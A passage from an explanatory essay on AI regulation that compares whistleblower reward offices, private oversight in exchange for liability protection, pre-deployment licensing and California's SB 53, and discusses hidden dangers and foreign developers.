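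**A whistleblower office with rewards** would focus on the second and third steps of the chain. In Beri and Baker's proposal, the office would accept anonymous tips, investigate them and pay people whose information led to a penalty. It could also advise employees who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company broke the law. This advice would help someone who cannot tell whether she is a covered employee or whether a danger is serious enough.

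SB 53's fines are so small that adding such an office to the law would mainly improve advice and investigation. The office would also struggle with dangers that break no law, because there would be no penalty to share.

Dean Ball proposes **private oversight in exchange for protection from some lawsuits**. A government commission would license several private regulators, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each regulator would set safety standards and audit its members every year. In return, members could not face tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

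Ball argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody sues the telephone company over a fraudster's call. The comparison is weaker for models that give expert help with a weapon, since a telephone company does not supply the fraudster's plan. Ball also notes that roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs.

A developer would lose the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model. OpenAI could therefore still be sued over the Hugging Face breach. But if a terrorist misused a certified model and the developer had been merely careless, victims could recover nothing from the developer. Ball suggests that legislators could limit or remove the protection for very large harms, which would address much of this problem.

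Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company it oversees. The threat of revocation gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators, but revocation would also punish them for a rival's failure. The commission might hesitate to use such a drastic penalty, and Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid is meant to solve this problem.

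**Licensing before deployment** would require a developer to wait until a regulator is satisfied before releasing a model, even if nobody objects. Under the other three packages, the developer can usually release it unless someone objects.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A developer would need permission to train a model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would check the results before allowing the release, and safety duties would continue afterwards.

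The plan cites the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs.

Licensing depends on good tests, which do not yet exist for every danger. A developer might also secretly use an unapproved model inside the company, which *Certified Safe* lists among the plan's main challenges. It recommends stronger whistleblower protection, so even the strictest package would rely on insiders to reveal hidden models and falsified results. Testing could also delay useful models and cost more than small developers can afford.

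| Package | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published promises that the state can enforce | Little checking, and small fines |
| Whistleblower office with rewards | More reports and better investigation | Needs rules to enforce and large fines |
| Ball's private oversight | Standards and yearly audits for companies that join | Companies can decline, and some victims of misuse get nothing |
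| Licensing before deployment | No release until the regulator approves | Unreliable tests and secret internal use |

### Hidden dangers and distant developers

None of these packages can reliably catch a danger that neither insiders nor testers recognise. A model might pass every licensing test, satisfy its auditors and give employees no reason to worry. Liability would usually still apply afterwards, but it could not undo a catastrophe. Mandatory monitoring after release might reveal early signs of danger while the developer can still restrict the model. Monitoring works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies or stop users from removing safeguards.

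A developer in another country may also be beyond the reach of American law. A government can refuse it access to the domestic market, as the European Union can, or restrict its supply of advanced chips. Ball expects these restrictions to slow rival countries but not stop them from building frontier models. He thinks private regulators could work across borders more easily than governments, but a foreign developer would still have to agree to join.

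Beri and Baker suggest that whistleblowers could also help by reporting chip smuggling or breaches of an international agreement. The United States could offer visas to foreign insiders who come forward. An American official who learns about a smuggling network can try to block its next shipment, but has no power to inspect a foreign developer's models or order the developer to stop training.
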